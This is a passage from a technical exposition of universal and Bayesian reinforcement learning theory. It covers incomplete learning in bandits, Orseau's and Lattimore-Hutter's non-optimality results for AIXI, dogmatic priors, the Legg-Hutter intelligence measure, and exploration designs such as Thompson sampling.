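If the true success probability is 0.9, the first pull fails with probability 0.1, and the agent then abandons the arm and earns 0.5 per step forever instead of an average of 0.9. It can also abandon the arm later, for example after a success followed by two failures. The total probability that it abandons the better arm is about 0.13. If the true success probability is 0.3, the agent correctly leaves the arm eventually with probability 1. Under the prior, about 12 per cent of the agents that leave have left the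 better arm.

This example contains no traps, because there is only one state and the agent could return to the unknown arm at any time. The problem also doesn't depend on the agent being unusually impatient. The table gives a threshold for the posterior weight on 0.9, below which one more pull would not be worthwhile even if it gave the agent perfect information. It also shows how many initial failures are enough to push the weight below that threshold.

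| γ | Weight below which the agent certainly leaves | Opening failures that suffice | Probability of these failures if the truth is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.130 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.048 | 2 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 3 | 0.001 |

The agent may leave earlier than this, so the last column is a lower bound on the probability of a wrong exit. The bound shrinks as γ approaches 1 but is positive for every γ below 1, because some finite run of failures is always long enough to make the agent leave. Brezzi and Lai (2000) showed in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* that discounting also leads to incomplete learning in a general bandit model where Gittins's strategy is optimal.

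An agent can avoid incomplete learning and lose almost no value, as measured from the first step. Easley and Kiefer (1989), in *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data*, proved that for any small ε, some policy within ε of the optimal value lets the agent learn every parameter that the data can identify. They also found that other policies within ε of the optimum behave very differently in the limit. In the example, an agent could follow the Bayes-optimal policy for 20 steps and then return to the unknown arm often enough to learn the truth. Only 0.7^20, or about 0.0008, of the discount weight lies beyond step 20, so this plan loses at most 0.0008 as measured from the first step. But an agent that left after one failure and reaches step 21 with a posterior of 0.125 would still lose about 0.024 by trying the arm then, as measured from step 21, which is no less than it would have lost by trying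 the arm right after leaving.

### Missing the usual learning guarantees

Theorists often judge a reinforcement learning algorithm by how many steps it performs badly. An algorithm is PAC-MDP ("probably approximately correct" in Markov decision processes) if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its value is within ε of the best possible value at all but a limited number of steps. The bad steps can come at any time, but their number may grow only polynomially with the numbers of states and actions, the horizon, 1/ε and 1/δ.

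The agent in the example does not meet this standard. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it would have to perform well at all but finitely many steps with probability 0.95. But when the true value is 0.9, it has a 0.13 probability of losing 0.4 at every step after some point.

In *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, Kolter and Ng (2009) attributed the failure to an exploration bonus that shrinks too quickly. Suppose an algorithm scores each action by its average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the number of trials n grows. The typical error in the average shrinks like 1/√n, so a bonus that shrinks faster eventually becomes too small to compensate for an unlucky average. They proved that no algorithm whose bonus is at most β/n^p, with p above 1/2, is PAC-MDP.

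Their proof uses an arm that gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and a known arm whose reward is slightly below 3/4. Suppose, for example, that the bonus after n pulls is 1/n and the known arm gives 0.703. After 22 pulls of the better arm, its bonus is about 0.045. With probability 0.16, it has given at most 14 rewards, an average of at most 0.636, so its score (the average plus the bonus) is at most 0.682. The algorithm then switches to the known arm. The better arm's average and bonus change only when it is pulled, so the algorithm never pulls it again. The algorithm may also switch before the 22nd pull, which can only raise the probability of failure.

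The Bayes-optimal policy has no explicit exploration bonus, but Kolter and Ng used one to bound how much extra reward it could gain by updating its beliefs. Under a Dirichlet prior, one more observation of an action changes the predicted probabilities of its outcomes by an amount proportional to 1/n, where n includes the prior's counts. Over a horizon of H steps, a bonus of 2H²/(1 + n) is therefore enough to cover any such gain. This bonus shrinks too fast to meet the PAC-MDP standard, and Kolter and Ng conclude that Bayesian exploration itself is not PAC-MDP and may never find the optimal policy for some MDPs.

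The same bound also implies that an algorithm that plans with the current average probabilities and adds this bonus comes within ε of the Bayes-optimal value at all but a polynomial number of steps. That number is proportional to |S||A|H⁶/ε², apart from a logarithmic factor, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The PAC-MDP bounds that Kolter and Ng cite for comparison grow like |S|²|A|H⁶/ε³, which is 100 times larger with ten states and ε = 0.1. However, the bounds concern different targets. The smaller one is for coming close to the Bayes-optimal policy, which is easier because the agent does not need to learn the true probabilities. It needs only enough evidence to ensure that further updates could add little reward.

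How much this matters in practice depends on the problem. Kolter and Ng tested their algorithm on a five-state chain where the agent's chosen action was replaced by its opposite 20 per cent of the time. With suitably chosen constants, the algorithm earned more than a PAC-MDP algorithm with a 1/√n bonus, and settling on a poor policy was not a large concern. They note that their negative theorem covers a fairly extreme case and implies only a small loss. The loss is 0.047 per step in the numerical version above, but it can be much larger when the prior allows only a few widely separated possibilities, as in the 0.9-or-0.3 example.

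### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

PAC-MDP guarantees count bad steps in finite MDPs. For larger environment classes, where no useful limit on the number of bad steps may exist, asymptotic optimality asks only what happens in the long run. Let h_k be the history before step k that a policy π produces in the true environment μ. The policy's loss from that point, compared with the best value still attainable, is

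loss_k = V*_μ(h_k) − V_μ^π(h_k)

The policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if loss_k tends to zero in every environment of the class, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the average (loss_1 + … + loss_n)/n tends to zero in every environment of the class. If the environment or policy is random, these limits must hold with probability 1.

A strongly optimal policy is always weakly optimal, but the reverse is false. For example, a policy that makes a serious mistake at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on makes only a thousand mistakes in the first million steps, so its average loss tends to zero even though its loss at those steps may not. Lattimore and Hutter introduced the average to allow a vanishing fraction of serious errors, which they believe an agent must make to learn its environment.

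In the 0.9-or-0.3 bandit, the Bayes-optimal agent meets neither standard, because once it wrongly abandons the unknown arm, it loses 0.4 at every step. An agent that pulls the unknown arm at every square-numbered step, and otherwise pulls the arm its posterior favours, learns the truth with probability 1 and is weakly but not strongly optimal.

No deterministic policy can be strongly optimal for this bandit at γ = 0.7. Suppose the truth is 0.3. If the agent had a positive probability of giving up the unknown arm for good, it would do so after some finite sequence of results. The same sequence has a positive probability when the truth is 0.9, in which case giving up is a permanent error. A strongly optimal agent would therefore have to keep testing the arm forever, but when the truth is 0.3, each test loses it 0.3 · 0.2 = 0.06 in normalised value at that step.

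A randomised policy can avoid this problem. If the agent tests the arm with probability 1/k at step k, the expected reward lost to testing at each step tends to zero. The sum of 1/k is infinite, so the agent still tests the arm infinitely often with probability 1. The restriction to deterministic policies therefore matters for the negative theorems below.

### Orseau's theorem

Hutter conjectured in his 2005 book that AIXI is asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. Lattimore and Hutter describe this as a conjecture about weak optimality, while *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes it as one about strong optimality. Laurent Orseau refuted the conjecture in 2010. His proof covers agents with infinite horizons and any fixed prior. His 2013 paper, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions*, addresses the same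 problem for agents whose horizon is a computable function of time.

The theorem's two main premises are that the environment class contains every computable environment and that the agent has a static prior, meaning it sets its weights once and then changes them only by Bayes' rule. *AIXIjs* states the general conclusion that no Bayes-optimal policy is asymptotically optimal in any such class. The result does not depend on an unlucky choice of universal Turing machine.

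Lattimore and Hutter's key idea is to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring. A simplified case shows why. Suppose the true environment μ has two actions, α, which always gives 1/2, and β, which always gives 0. Let γ = 0.9, and suppose the agent expects α to keep giving 1/2, so it would try β only in the hope of something better.

Before a trial of β, let q be the mixture's probability that the result will differ from 0. Even if every surprise led to the maximum value of 1, a trial followed by a return to α would be worth at most

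q · 1 + (1 − q) · 0.9 · 0.5

This exceeds the 0.5 from staying with α only if q is above 1/11. But the trial gives 0, since μ is the true environment. Bayes' rule then divides the weight of μ by 1 − q, so the weight rises by a factor of at least 1.1. The weight cannot exceed 1, which limits the number of trials. If it starts at 2^(−100), the agent can try β at most 727 times. A similar count works if the agent tries β several times in a row before returning to α, since each unsuccessful series also removes a fixed share of the weight that favoured it.

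Let t_0 be a step after the last trial, and let ν be a second environment that gives the same percepts as μ before t_0. From t_0 onwards, α still gives 1/2, but β gives 1 whenever the agent takes it. A Bayes-optimal agent in ν sees what it would have seen in μ, so it stops trying β at the same point. From t_0 onwards it earns 1/2 at every step when it could earn 1, and this permanent loss rules out weak as well as strong optimality.

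ν can be computed from the program for μ and the number t_0, so it has a positive prior weight. After t_0 the agent never receives evidence favoring μ over ν. But ν is one of many environments in which β becomes worthwhile at some time, and their combined weight is too small to justify giving up a single step's reward.

The simplified argument covers only an agent that explores in the hope of more reward. A prior can also make the agent keep choosing β because it expects α to cause harm. If the agent does this at a steady rate, it fails in μ itself, where α is harmless and gives more reward.

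Lattimore and Hutter call the result somewhat surprising, because people normally assume that Bayesian agents balance exploring and exploiting in a principled way. They compare it with theorems by Diaconis and Freedman, who showed that a Bayesian statistician's beliefs can fail to converge to the truth even when observation is passive, though that failure differs greatly in its details. AIXI stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment, which *From AGI to ASI* presents as an advantage over agents that receive a bonus for novelty. AIXI is certain enough by its own assessment, but how much certainty it needs depends on the size of the reward at stake and the discount. In the bandit example, the agent stops exploring when there is still a 1 in 8 probability that the other arm is better.

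### What no deterministic agent can do

Orseau's theorem concerns Bayesian agents, so it leaves open whether some other design would succeed. Lattimore and Hutter studied this question for the class of all deterministic computable environments. In their negative theorem a policy is a deterministic function from histories to actions, which may itself be incomputable. The theorem has three parts:

1. If the discount is computable, no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal.
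2. No computable policy is weakly asymptotically optimal, whatever the discount.
3. If γ_k = 1/(k(k + 1)), no policy is weakly asymptotically optimal, whether computable or not.

Each proof starts with an environment in which a good policy must limit its exploration, then constructs a second environment that gives that policy the same observations but has a reward where the policy no longer explores.

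**Strong optimality.** In the first environment, "up" always gives 1/2 and "down" always gives 0. If a policy plays down throughout a block of consecutive steps that carries just over a quarter of the remaining discount weight, its value at the start of the block is at most 3/8, while the optimal value is 1/2. Such a block lasts three steps at γ = 0.9. Under the discount 1/(k(k + 1)), it lasts about a third of the number of steps taken so far, or roughly 100 steps at step 300. A strongly optimal policy can play down throughout such a block only finitely often, so there is a step T after which it never does.

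The second environment is identical until T. After that, an agent that plays down for one whole block unlocks a reward of 1 for every later down. The policy never completes a block, so its value stays at or below 1/2. An agent that played down from any later step onwards would have a value of at least 3/4, so the policy permanently falls short by at least 1/4. The environment has to calculate how long a block is, so the discount must be computable. Lattimore and Hutter think that strongly optimal policies probably exist for some incomputable discounts, but that these discounts would be pathological.

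The agent can always try again, because the hidden reward remains available at every step and playing up does no lasting damage. The difficulty comes from the size of the class. A single test could provide evidence in the bandit, but here a test must last for a certain time before the agent learns anything from it, and that time can grow with the agent's horizon.

**Computable policies.** The second part is a diagonal argument, which Lattimore and Hutter credit to Legg. Given a computable policy, the environment runs the same program to predict the policy's next action, then gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other. The policy earns 0 forever, although 1 is available at every step. This environment is about as complex as the policy. Lattimore and Hutter regard this as a serious concern if the world is adversarial or contains other learning agents, but doubt that the world is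 like this in general. The argument also requires the environment to predict the action exactly. A policy that chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin earns an average of 1/2 per step in any environment that gives 1 for one action and 0 for the other.

**Weak optimality with a growing horizon.** The third part is the most surprising, because the agent may make infinitely many mistakes and use an incomputable policy. Under the discount γ_k = 1/(k(k + 1)), half of the remaining weight at step t falls in the next t steps. Suppose up gives a reward of 1/2, down gives 1/4, and the policy plays down from step t to step 2t. At each step in the first half of that period, the low rewards still ahead reduce the policy's value by at least 1/16. The average loss over all steps up to 2t is then at least about 1/64. If this happened for infinitely many t, the average loss would not tend to zero,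 so a weakly optimal policy can do this only finitely many times.

As before, the second environment differs from the first only after that time. It gives the same rewards as the first until the agent has played down from some step t until step 2t, and from then on it gives 1 for down. An agent that starts playing down at step t earns 1/4 per step until step 2t and 1 per step afterwards. The first period carries half of the remaining weight, so the agent's value is 5/8. The policy never plays down for long enough to earn the higher reward, so its value is at most 1/2 and its loss is at least 1/8 at every late step.

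For example, an agent at step 1,000 would have to play down until step 2,000 to find out whether the reward exists. If it found nothing and tried again at step 10,000, the test would last until step 20,000. By the end of each test, the agent has spent half of all its steps on that test, so it cannot repeat such tests forever, but stopping isn't safe either. Lattimore and Hutter expect the same result for other computable discounts whose horizon grows at least in proportion to the agent's age.

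The self-optimising result for ergodic MDPs requires a growing horizon, but a growing horizon does harm in the class of all deterministic computable environments. The exploration needed there can grow as fast as the horizon, so the fraction of the horizon spent exploring may never fall.

### A policy that keeps exploring

With geometric discounting the horizon is constant, and tests of a bounded length are enough to find any difference that matters to the agent at a given tolerance. Lattimore and Hutter use this to construct a policy that is weakly asymptotically optimal, with probability 1, in every deterministic computable environment. It works as follows:

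1. List all the environments in the class. At each step, find the first one on the list that agrees with the whole history, and take the action that would be best in it.
2. At step k, start a burst of exploration with probability 1/k. The burst lasts about log k steps, during which the agent chooses its actions by tossing a fair coin.

In the first million steps, the agent starts about 14 exploration bursts and spends roughly 100 steps exploring in total. The fraction of time it spends exploring tends to zero, so exploration does not prevent weak optimality.

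The agent also eventually keeps one model forever. An environment inconsistent with the history is ruled out permanently, and the true environment is always consistent with it, so the agent can move down the list only finitely many times. Suppose that acting on this final model left a lasting average loss. Steps with a substantial loss would then be frequent enough that infinitely many bursts would start at them. In each of these bursts, the coin has a fixed positive probability of producing exactly the actions that are optimal in the true environment for as long as the horizon matters, so with probability 1 this happens in some burst. The resulting percepts would contradict the model, which is impossible if the agent keeps it forever. The model's policy therefore has no lasting average loss.

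This proof shows that a policy exists but gives no guarantee within a realistic time. For γ = 0.9 and a lasting average loss of 0.1, the bursts must last about 36 steps. Such bursts start only when log k reaches 36, at about step 4 · 10^15, and the coin flips then produce the right actions with probability about one in 140 billion. The policy is also incomputable, because no program can in general find the first computable environment that is consistent with a history.

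Lattimore and Hutter note that if the list is ordered by complexity, the policy is probably quite similar to AIXI, except that it keeps exploring. They believe that adding a similar exploration component to AIXI would make it weakly optimal too.

### Which failures are specific to Bayesian agents

The positive result lets us distinguish what a Bayes-optimal agent fails to do from what no deterministic agent can do. In the table, "computable" means the class of all deterministic computable environments.

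| Class and discount | Standard | Bayes-optimal policy | Other policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9-or-0.3 bandit, γ = 0.7 | Weak | Fails | Some succeed |
| 0.9-or-0.3 bandit, γ = 0.7 | Strong | Fails | Only randomised ones can succeed |
| Computable, geometric | Weak | Fails | An incomputable one succeeds |
| Computable, geometric | Strong | Fails | No deterministic one succeeds |
| Computable, 1/(k(k + 1)) | Weak | Fails | No deterministic one succeeds |

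The failures attributable to Bayes-optimality are in the first and third rows. In both cases, the agent could have reached the standard by continuing to test alternatives at a decreasing rate, but it does not because each test would lower its expected discounted reward. The last row is not evidence against AIXI in particular.

Even the first and third rows may not show a fault, depending on what the designer wants. Cohen and colleagues argue that an agent may reasonably decide, given its prior and its observations, that further exploration is not worth the risk. Their example is a Bayes-optimal agent with γ = 0.9 that has to explore early in its life. From step 100 onwards, exploration is so unlikely to lead to more reward that it does not justify the reward lost. Their argument is most persuasive where exploration can destroy the agent. In the bandit, exploring can lose only a little reward,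 although the agent has still weighed that loss correctly under its own beliefs. At the start, the Bayes-optimal policy in the bandit has a value of about 0.64, compared with 0.6 for always pulling the unknown arm and 0.5 for never pulling it.

A designer who is dissatisfied when the agent leaves the 0.9 arm probably cares more about the distant future than a discount factor γ of 0.7 implies. Raising γ to 0.99 makes the agent much less likely to leave that arm in this bandit. It does not remove the problem in the class of all computable environments, because Orseau's theorem applies at every γ below 1.

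## How much depends on the prior

No choice of prior makes AIXI asymptotically optimal, but the prior still determines how well AIXI performs. Leike and Hutter showed that a bad prior can make AIXI imitate almost any computable policy, including one that always does nothing.

### Why prediction tolerates a bad prior

AIXI's prior depends on the universal machine used to measure complexity. In passive prediction, this dependence does limited harm. Suppose a predictor sees a computable sequence of binary digits and always bets on the digit that its mixture considers more probable. Whenever it bets wrong, the mixture gave the correct digit a probability of at most 1/2, so Bayes' rule at least doubles the weight of the true sequence. That weight starts at about 2^(−K), where K is the sequence's complexity, and cannot exceed 1, so the predictor makes at most about K errors.

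*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) notes that switching universal machines changes K by at most the length of an interpreter that lets one machine run the other's programs. If the interpreter takes 1,000 bits, the limit on the number of errors rises by at most 1,000, however long the sequence is.

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller gives an extreme example of a bad machine. If s is the string produced by a million coin tosses, an ordinary universal machine needs a program of about a million bits to print s, so it gives s a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine prints s if its input is 0, and otherwise removes a leading 1 and runs the rest as an ordinary program. This machine is also universal, but it gives s a probability above 1/2.

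A predictor that used the second machine would start by expecting s. At the first digit that differed from s, it would drop that hypothesis and predict as it would with the ordinary machine. The bad prior would cause at most one additional error. An agent may never receive such a correction, because its observations depend on its actions. Leike and Hutter conclude that no comparable theorem can hold for AIXI.

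### The dogmatic prior

Choose any computable policy π, such as always doing nothing, and a small number ε. Let ξ be an ordinary universal mixture. Leike and Hutter construct an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. From the first action that π would not take, ν gives a reward of 0 forever. They then define a new mixture:

ξ′ = 1/2 · ν + ε/2 · ξ

The two weights sum to less than 1, which the definition of a universal prior allows. Every computable environment still has positive weight because it is part of ξ, so ξ′ is also a universal mixture. After rescaling, ν has weight 1/(1 + ε) and ξ has weight ε/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.1, these are about 0.909 and 0.091.

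ν and ξ give every percept the same probability while the agent follows π, so Bayes' rule leaves their weights unchanged. The agent can follow π for a million steps and still give ν a weight of 0.909.

After any such history h, the agent compares two options. Following π has the same value in ν as in ξ, so its value in ξ′ is V_ξ^π(h). Deviating from π earns nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its value is at most

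0.909 · 0 + 0.091 · 1 = 0.091

The agent therefore follows π whenever it expects π to earn more than 0.1. Leike and Hutter prove this for every computable policy and every positive threshold ε, and they call ξ′ a dogmatic prior.

Suppose that doing nothing earns 0.2 at every step, while another action would earn 1. Bayesian agents learn the value of their own policy, so this agent's estimate approaches 0.2. If the estimate never falls to 0.1, the agent does nothing forever. Taking the other action once would refute ν, which gives only zero rewards after a deviation. But the agent never tries it, because it expects to lose almost all its future reward by doing so.

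The agent may deviate if doing nothing earns very little. If doing nothing earns 0.05, deviating becomes worthwhile once the agent expects it to earn more than 0.55 in ξ, since 0.091 · 0.55 ≈ 0.05. If the agent then receives any reward, the weight of ν drops to zero and the agent uses the ordinary mixture from then on.

The dogmatic prior can even make AIXI fail at sequence prediction when the agent has to announce its predictions to earn rewards. Leike and Hutter consider a policy π that gets only every third digit right, while tossing a coin would get half of them right. With γ = 0.9, the value of this policy never falls below about 0.3, so an agent with ε = 0.1 keeps to it. The agent may know the correct digit each time, because a reward of 0 also reveals the last digit, but announcing it would mean deviating from π.

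An agent that looks only one step ahead avoids this failure. At a step where π is certain to announce the wrong digit, following π earns no reward, so the agent loses nothing by deviating.

Similar priors can keep an agent pulling any bandit arm with a positive expected reward, or repeating any loop of a Markov decision process (MDP) that yields some reward. Leike and Hutter note that the problem affects Bayesian agents generally if a designer can reweight the environments freely. Ergodic MDPs with an unbounded effective horizon are an exception.

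"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" also shows that for any computable policy and any tolerance, some universal prior brings AIXI's value within that tolerance of the policy's value in every environment. AIXI has to imitate the policy only until the remaining discount weight is smaller than the tolerance, which takes 44 steps for γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.01. The prior can make AIXI imitate the policy as long as the policy's expected value stays above a chosen ε > 0. There are finitely many histories up to that length, and the policy has a positive expected value after each of them, so ε can be set below all of these values.

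*Realism about the external world* (2026) uses Solomonoff's prior in a theory of physics and counts a claim as a prediction only if it holds for every universal machine. This rule is workable for passive prediction, but it would allow almost no predictions about how AIXI behaves, since changing the machine can produce almost any computable behaviour.

### The indifference prior

Leike and Hutter's other construction applies to an agent with a known lifetime of m steps. If there are two actions, 0 and 1, each program for the new machine starts with a key of m random bits. At each step, the machine reverses the agent's action if the key's bit for that step is 1, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. It then runs the rest of the program on the ordinary machine with these altered actions.

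All keys of length m have the same weight, so the altered action is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the agent does. Past percepts may reveal earlier bits of the key but contain no information about the next one. The first m percepts therefore have the same probabilities under every policy. Every policy is Bayes-optimal, so the agent's actions depend entirely on how it breaks ties.

This construction is less troubling than the dogmatic prior because every program on the new machine is longer than m bits, and the machine works only for the lifetime it was built for. Leike and Hutter point out that prediction has the same weakness. If the shortest program takes more than m bits, Solomonoff's bound does not rule out an error at each of the first m steps.

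### Legg-Hutter intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from many fields and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", as Leike recounts. Their formal version, published in 2007, is

Υ_ξ(π) = Σ_ν w_ν · V_ν^π

where the sum runs over the computable environments and the weights favour simpler ones, as in AIXI's prior. By linearity, the score of a policy equals its value in the mixture ξ, so AIXI has the highest possible score if it uses the same prior as the measure. An agent that minimises expected reward under that prior has the lowest.

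All scores lie strictly between 0 and 1, because the class includes environments that always give reward 1 and environments that always give reward 0. With a suitably symmetric prior, an agent that acts at random scores 1/2. AIXI is incomputable, but a computable policy can score as close to AIXI as desired by storing AIXI's responses for the first k steps in a table.

Some computable policies score almost as badly as possible under ξ, and a dogmatic prior can make AIXI imitate one of them. The resulting agent is nearly the least intelligent by the measure that uses ξ, even though it is maximally intelligent by the measure that uses its own prior.

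We can also keep the agent fixed and change the measure used to score it. Suppose AIXI's first action is a, and the measure gives a weight of 0.99 to an environment where a leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. It spreads the remaining 0.01 over the ordinary mixture. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while some other policies score at least 0.99. With a suitable prior, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

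Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is subjective. Balanced Pareto optimality is therefore not an objective standard either, because it is equivalent to having the maximum score. Ordinary Pareto optimality cannot distinguish between policies, since every policy in this class satisfies it.

Researchers still use the measure, usually with changes or qualifications. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), which studies the energy efficiency of intelligent systems, starts from the Legg-Hutter formula but calls it practically uncomputable. It instead uses a finite list of tasks, each with a weight and a performance score between 0 and 1. This makes the sum easy to calculate, but someone still has to choose the tasks and weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's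 razor that determines the weights.

*From AGI to ASI* uses the score to describe a continuum from human-level AI through superintelligence to AIXI, but calls this use "not literal". The report suggests that one could give more weight to tasks of human interest, and says that the choice of universal machine may matter in practice. Its comparison is qualitative, so it does not need an exact score. A claim that one system is more intelligent than another would depend more on the weights, unless the first system did better in every environment.

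### The search for a natural machine

The obvious reply to these results is that nobody would choose such a strange prior. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but a designer needs a criterion that excludes them. One candidate is the length of the interpreters between a proposed machine and a reference machine U. If both interpreters are short, neither machine can have short programs for environments that are very complicated on the other. Leike and Hutter give these upper limits for their own machines:

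| Prior | Bits to run the bad machine on U | Bits to run U on the bad machine |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| Dogmatic | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | −log₂ ε, rounded up |

Here K(U) is the length of the shortest program for U on U itself. With a lifetime of 1,000 steps, the indifference prior adds up to 1,000 bits to every ordinary program, so this criterion could exclude that prior. The dogmatic prior adds only 4 bits at ε = 0.1 and 20 bits at ε = 0.000001. Its interpreter is also short if π is simple, as doing nothing is. In passive prediction, 20 extra bits would allow at most 20 extra errors, but they are enough to make an acting agent keep to any policy that it expects to earn more than a millionth of the maximum reward.

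The criterion also depends on the choice of U, so the problem becomes choosing the reference machine. Müller tried to avoid using a reference machine. He proposed that natural machines are those that other machines can easily emulate. In his example, a strange machine needs one additional bit to emulate an ordinary one, while the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to emulate the strange one.

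To make this precise, he defined a random walk over universal machines. Once a machine has read one bit of input, its response to the remaining input defines another machine. If both bits lead to universal machines, the walk moves to one of them at random. If only one does, the walk moves to that machine. If the walk settled into a stationary distribution, in which each machine accounted for a fixed share of the steps in the long run, that share could serve as the machine's natural weight.

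Müller proved that no stationary distribution exists for the set of all universal machines. In some infinite chains, each machine very probably emulates the next, and the random walk from machine to machine has a positive probability of following such a chain forever. He compares these machines to a computer virus that produces slightly modified copies of itself.

Some smaller sets of machines do have stationary distributions, but none of these sets is uniquely natural. Renaming all the output strings by a computable rule produces another set of machines with the same properties. For instance, a physicist can encode the state of a gas by listing the particles' positions before their velocities or the other way round. The two encodings can give the same state different complexities, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either one. Müller concludes that every attempt to eliminate the dependence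 on the machine must fail.

His argument against a single correct machine is convincing, but it does not imply that all machines are equally reasonable, and a designer only needs to avoid the harmful ones. An ordinary programming language, chosen for other reasons, might well not give a dogmatic prior. Leike and Hutter's theorems do not settle whether it would, because they show only that bad universal machines exist.

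More recent work on prediction narrows the choice in other ways. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives what it calls a partial answer to the question of which universal machines are natural. If some classes of universal machines are especially suitable for induction, they must not assign arbitrary weights to machines or mixtures. The dogmatic prior relies on a similar freedom to choose weights, giving weight 1/2 to an environment made for the purpose.

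*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) justifies the prior by what is accessible from an "information vantage point", which it models as a universal computer with access to additional information. From that vantage point, a method can predict better than Solomonoff's only by building in more information about the data. But an agent that also has to act can still choose badly if its prior is dogmatic, even when it predicts everything it observes.

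### Subjective priors and early training

The argument that AIXI is optimal by construction also applies to AIXI with the dogmatic prior. By this argument, an agent that is 91 per cent sure that deviating leads to permanent zero reward is right not to deviate.

For an acting agent, universality is too weak a requirement, and the designer has to supply a prior that is reasonable in a stronger sense. Universal priors were attractive partly because experience would correct them. That correction can't be relied on when the agent acts, though it works for prediction, where the prior only needs to give positive weight to the true sequence.

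An operator could also train the agent before it can do harm, by overriding its choices and making it try actions it would otherwise avoid. In the example where another action earns 1, a single forced deviation is enough to refute ν.

A small change to the dogmatic prior can make a training period of fixed length ineffective. Let ν_n be an environment that behaves like ξ for the first n steps, whatever the agent does. If the agent deviates from π after step n, every later reward is 0. Training that ends before step n produces no evidence against ν_n, so the comparison between 0.1 and 0.091 still applies. A round number such as n = 1,000,000 adds few bits to the description of this environment.

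For any fixed prior, the total weight of the environments ν_n that start punishing after training ends tends to zero as training gets longer. Long enough training would therefore make them negligible, but the length needed depends on the prior. The forced actions must also be safe, because if a deviation really does lead to hell, the agent will end up there during training.

*From AGI to ASI* suggests gathering as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor or agent on it. Such data could correct a dogmatic prior if it showed the consequences of actions the agent avoids. More records of what happens when an agent complies would not change the weight of ν.

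### Probability that the mixture does not assign

Under a universal prior, the mixture's probabilities for the next percept can sum to less than 1, because some programs stop producing percepts and no algorithm can identify and remove all of them in advance. So even after fixing the machine, the designer still has to choose how the agent should value the missing probability. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines this choice.

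The usual value formula in effect treats the missing probability as the probability that the agent dies and receives no further reward. Wyeth and Hutter consider it equally natural to treat it as ignorance about what comes next. The assigned probabilities are then lower limits that many complete probability distributions satisfy. The agent can evaluate a policy by its lowest expected reward under any of these distributions, known as the Choquet integral. A third option is Solomonoff's, which rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

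The choice can change what the agent does. In an example from the paper, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2 with probability 1/2, and the remaining probability is missing because the environment may stop at that point. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and 1 and 2 are the only possible rewards. The values of always taking each action are:

| Treatment of the missing probability | Action 1 | Action 2 |
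|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, with the worst possible rewards | 1 | 4/3 |
| Rescaling | 1 | 2 |

Only an agent that treats the missing probability as death prefers action 1. In the second row, the worst outcome is a reward of 1 at every step, which is much better than no reward. If 0 were also a possible reward, the worst case would be 0 at every step and action 2 would again be worth 2/3. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the first two treatments always agree when rewards are non-negative and include 0.

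Treating the missing probability as death also makes the agent's choices depend on where zero lies on the reward scale. Subtracting 3 from both rewards in the example would normally leave the best policy unchanged. Here, it changes the values in the first row to −2 and −1/3, so the agent prefers action 2. When rewards are negative, the agent benefits from dying early, and Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work on the suicidal behaviour of such agents.

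They know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They are also unsure about their own alternative, because ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. They suggest looking for a philosophically justified way to rescale the probabilities instead.

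## Adding exploration, and what it costs

In the class of all computable environments, no prior makes a Bayes-optimal agent explore enough to be asymptotically optimal. A designer can instead change how the agent acts on its beliefs, so that it keeps testing alternatives that look worse. The table lists four such designs and their guarantees, which require the true environment to belong to the class. "Loss" again means the gap between a policy's value and the best value attainable from the current history.

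| Agent | Environment class | Discount | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | Any countable class | Any | Expected loss tends to zero |
| BayesExp | Any countable class | Horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age | Average loss over time tends to zero with probability 1 (weak optimality) |
| Optimistic agent | Finite class of deterministic environments | Geometric | Loss is zero from some step onwards |
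| Inq | Any countable class | Bounded horizon | Loss tends to zero with probability 1 (strong optimality) |

### Thompson sampling

William Thompson proposed this method for bandits in 1933. In general environments, Leike uses the following version:

1. Draw an environment at random, with probabilities equal to the posterior weights.
2. Follow the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon.
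3. Draw again from the updated posterior.

The tolerance that defines the effective horizon shrinks over time, so the rounds get longer. With γ = 0.9, a round lasts 22 steps at a tolerance of 0.1 and 44 steps at 0.01.

In the earlier bandit with an arm whose expected reward is either 0.9 or 0.3, the Bayes-optimal agent can permanently stop pulling that arm while the posterior weight of 0.9 is still 1/8. A Thompson sampling agent with the same posterior has a 1/8 chance of pulling the arm throughout its next round. The weight of the true environment never tends to zero, so if the arm's expected reward is 0.9, the Thompson sampling agent keeps returning to the arm until it has learned this.

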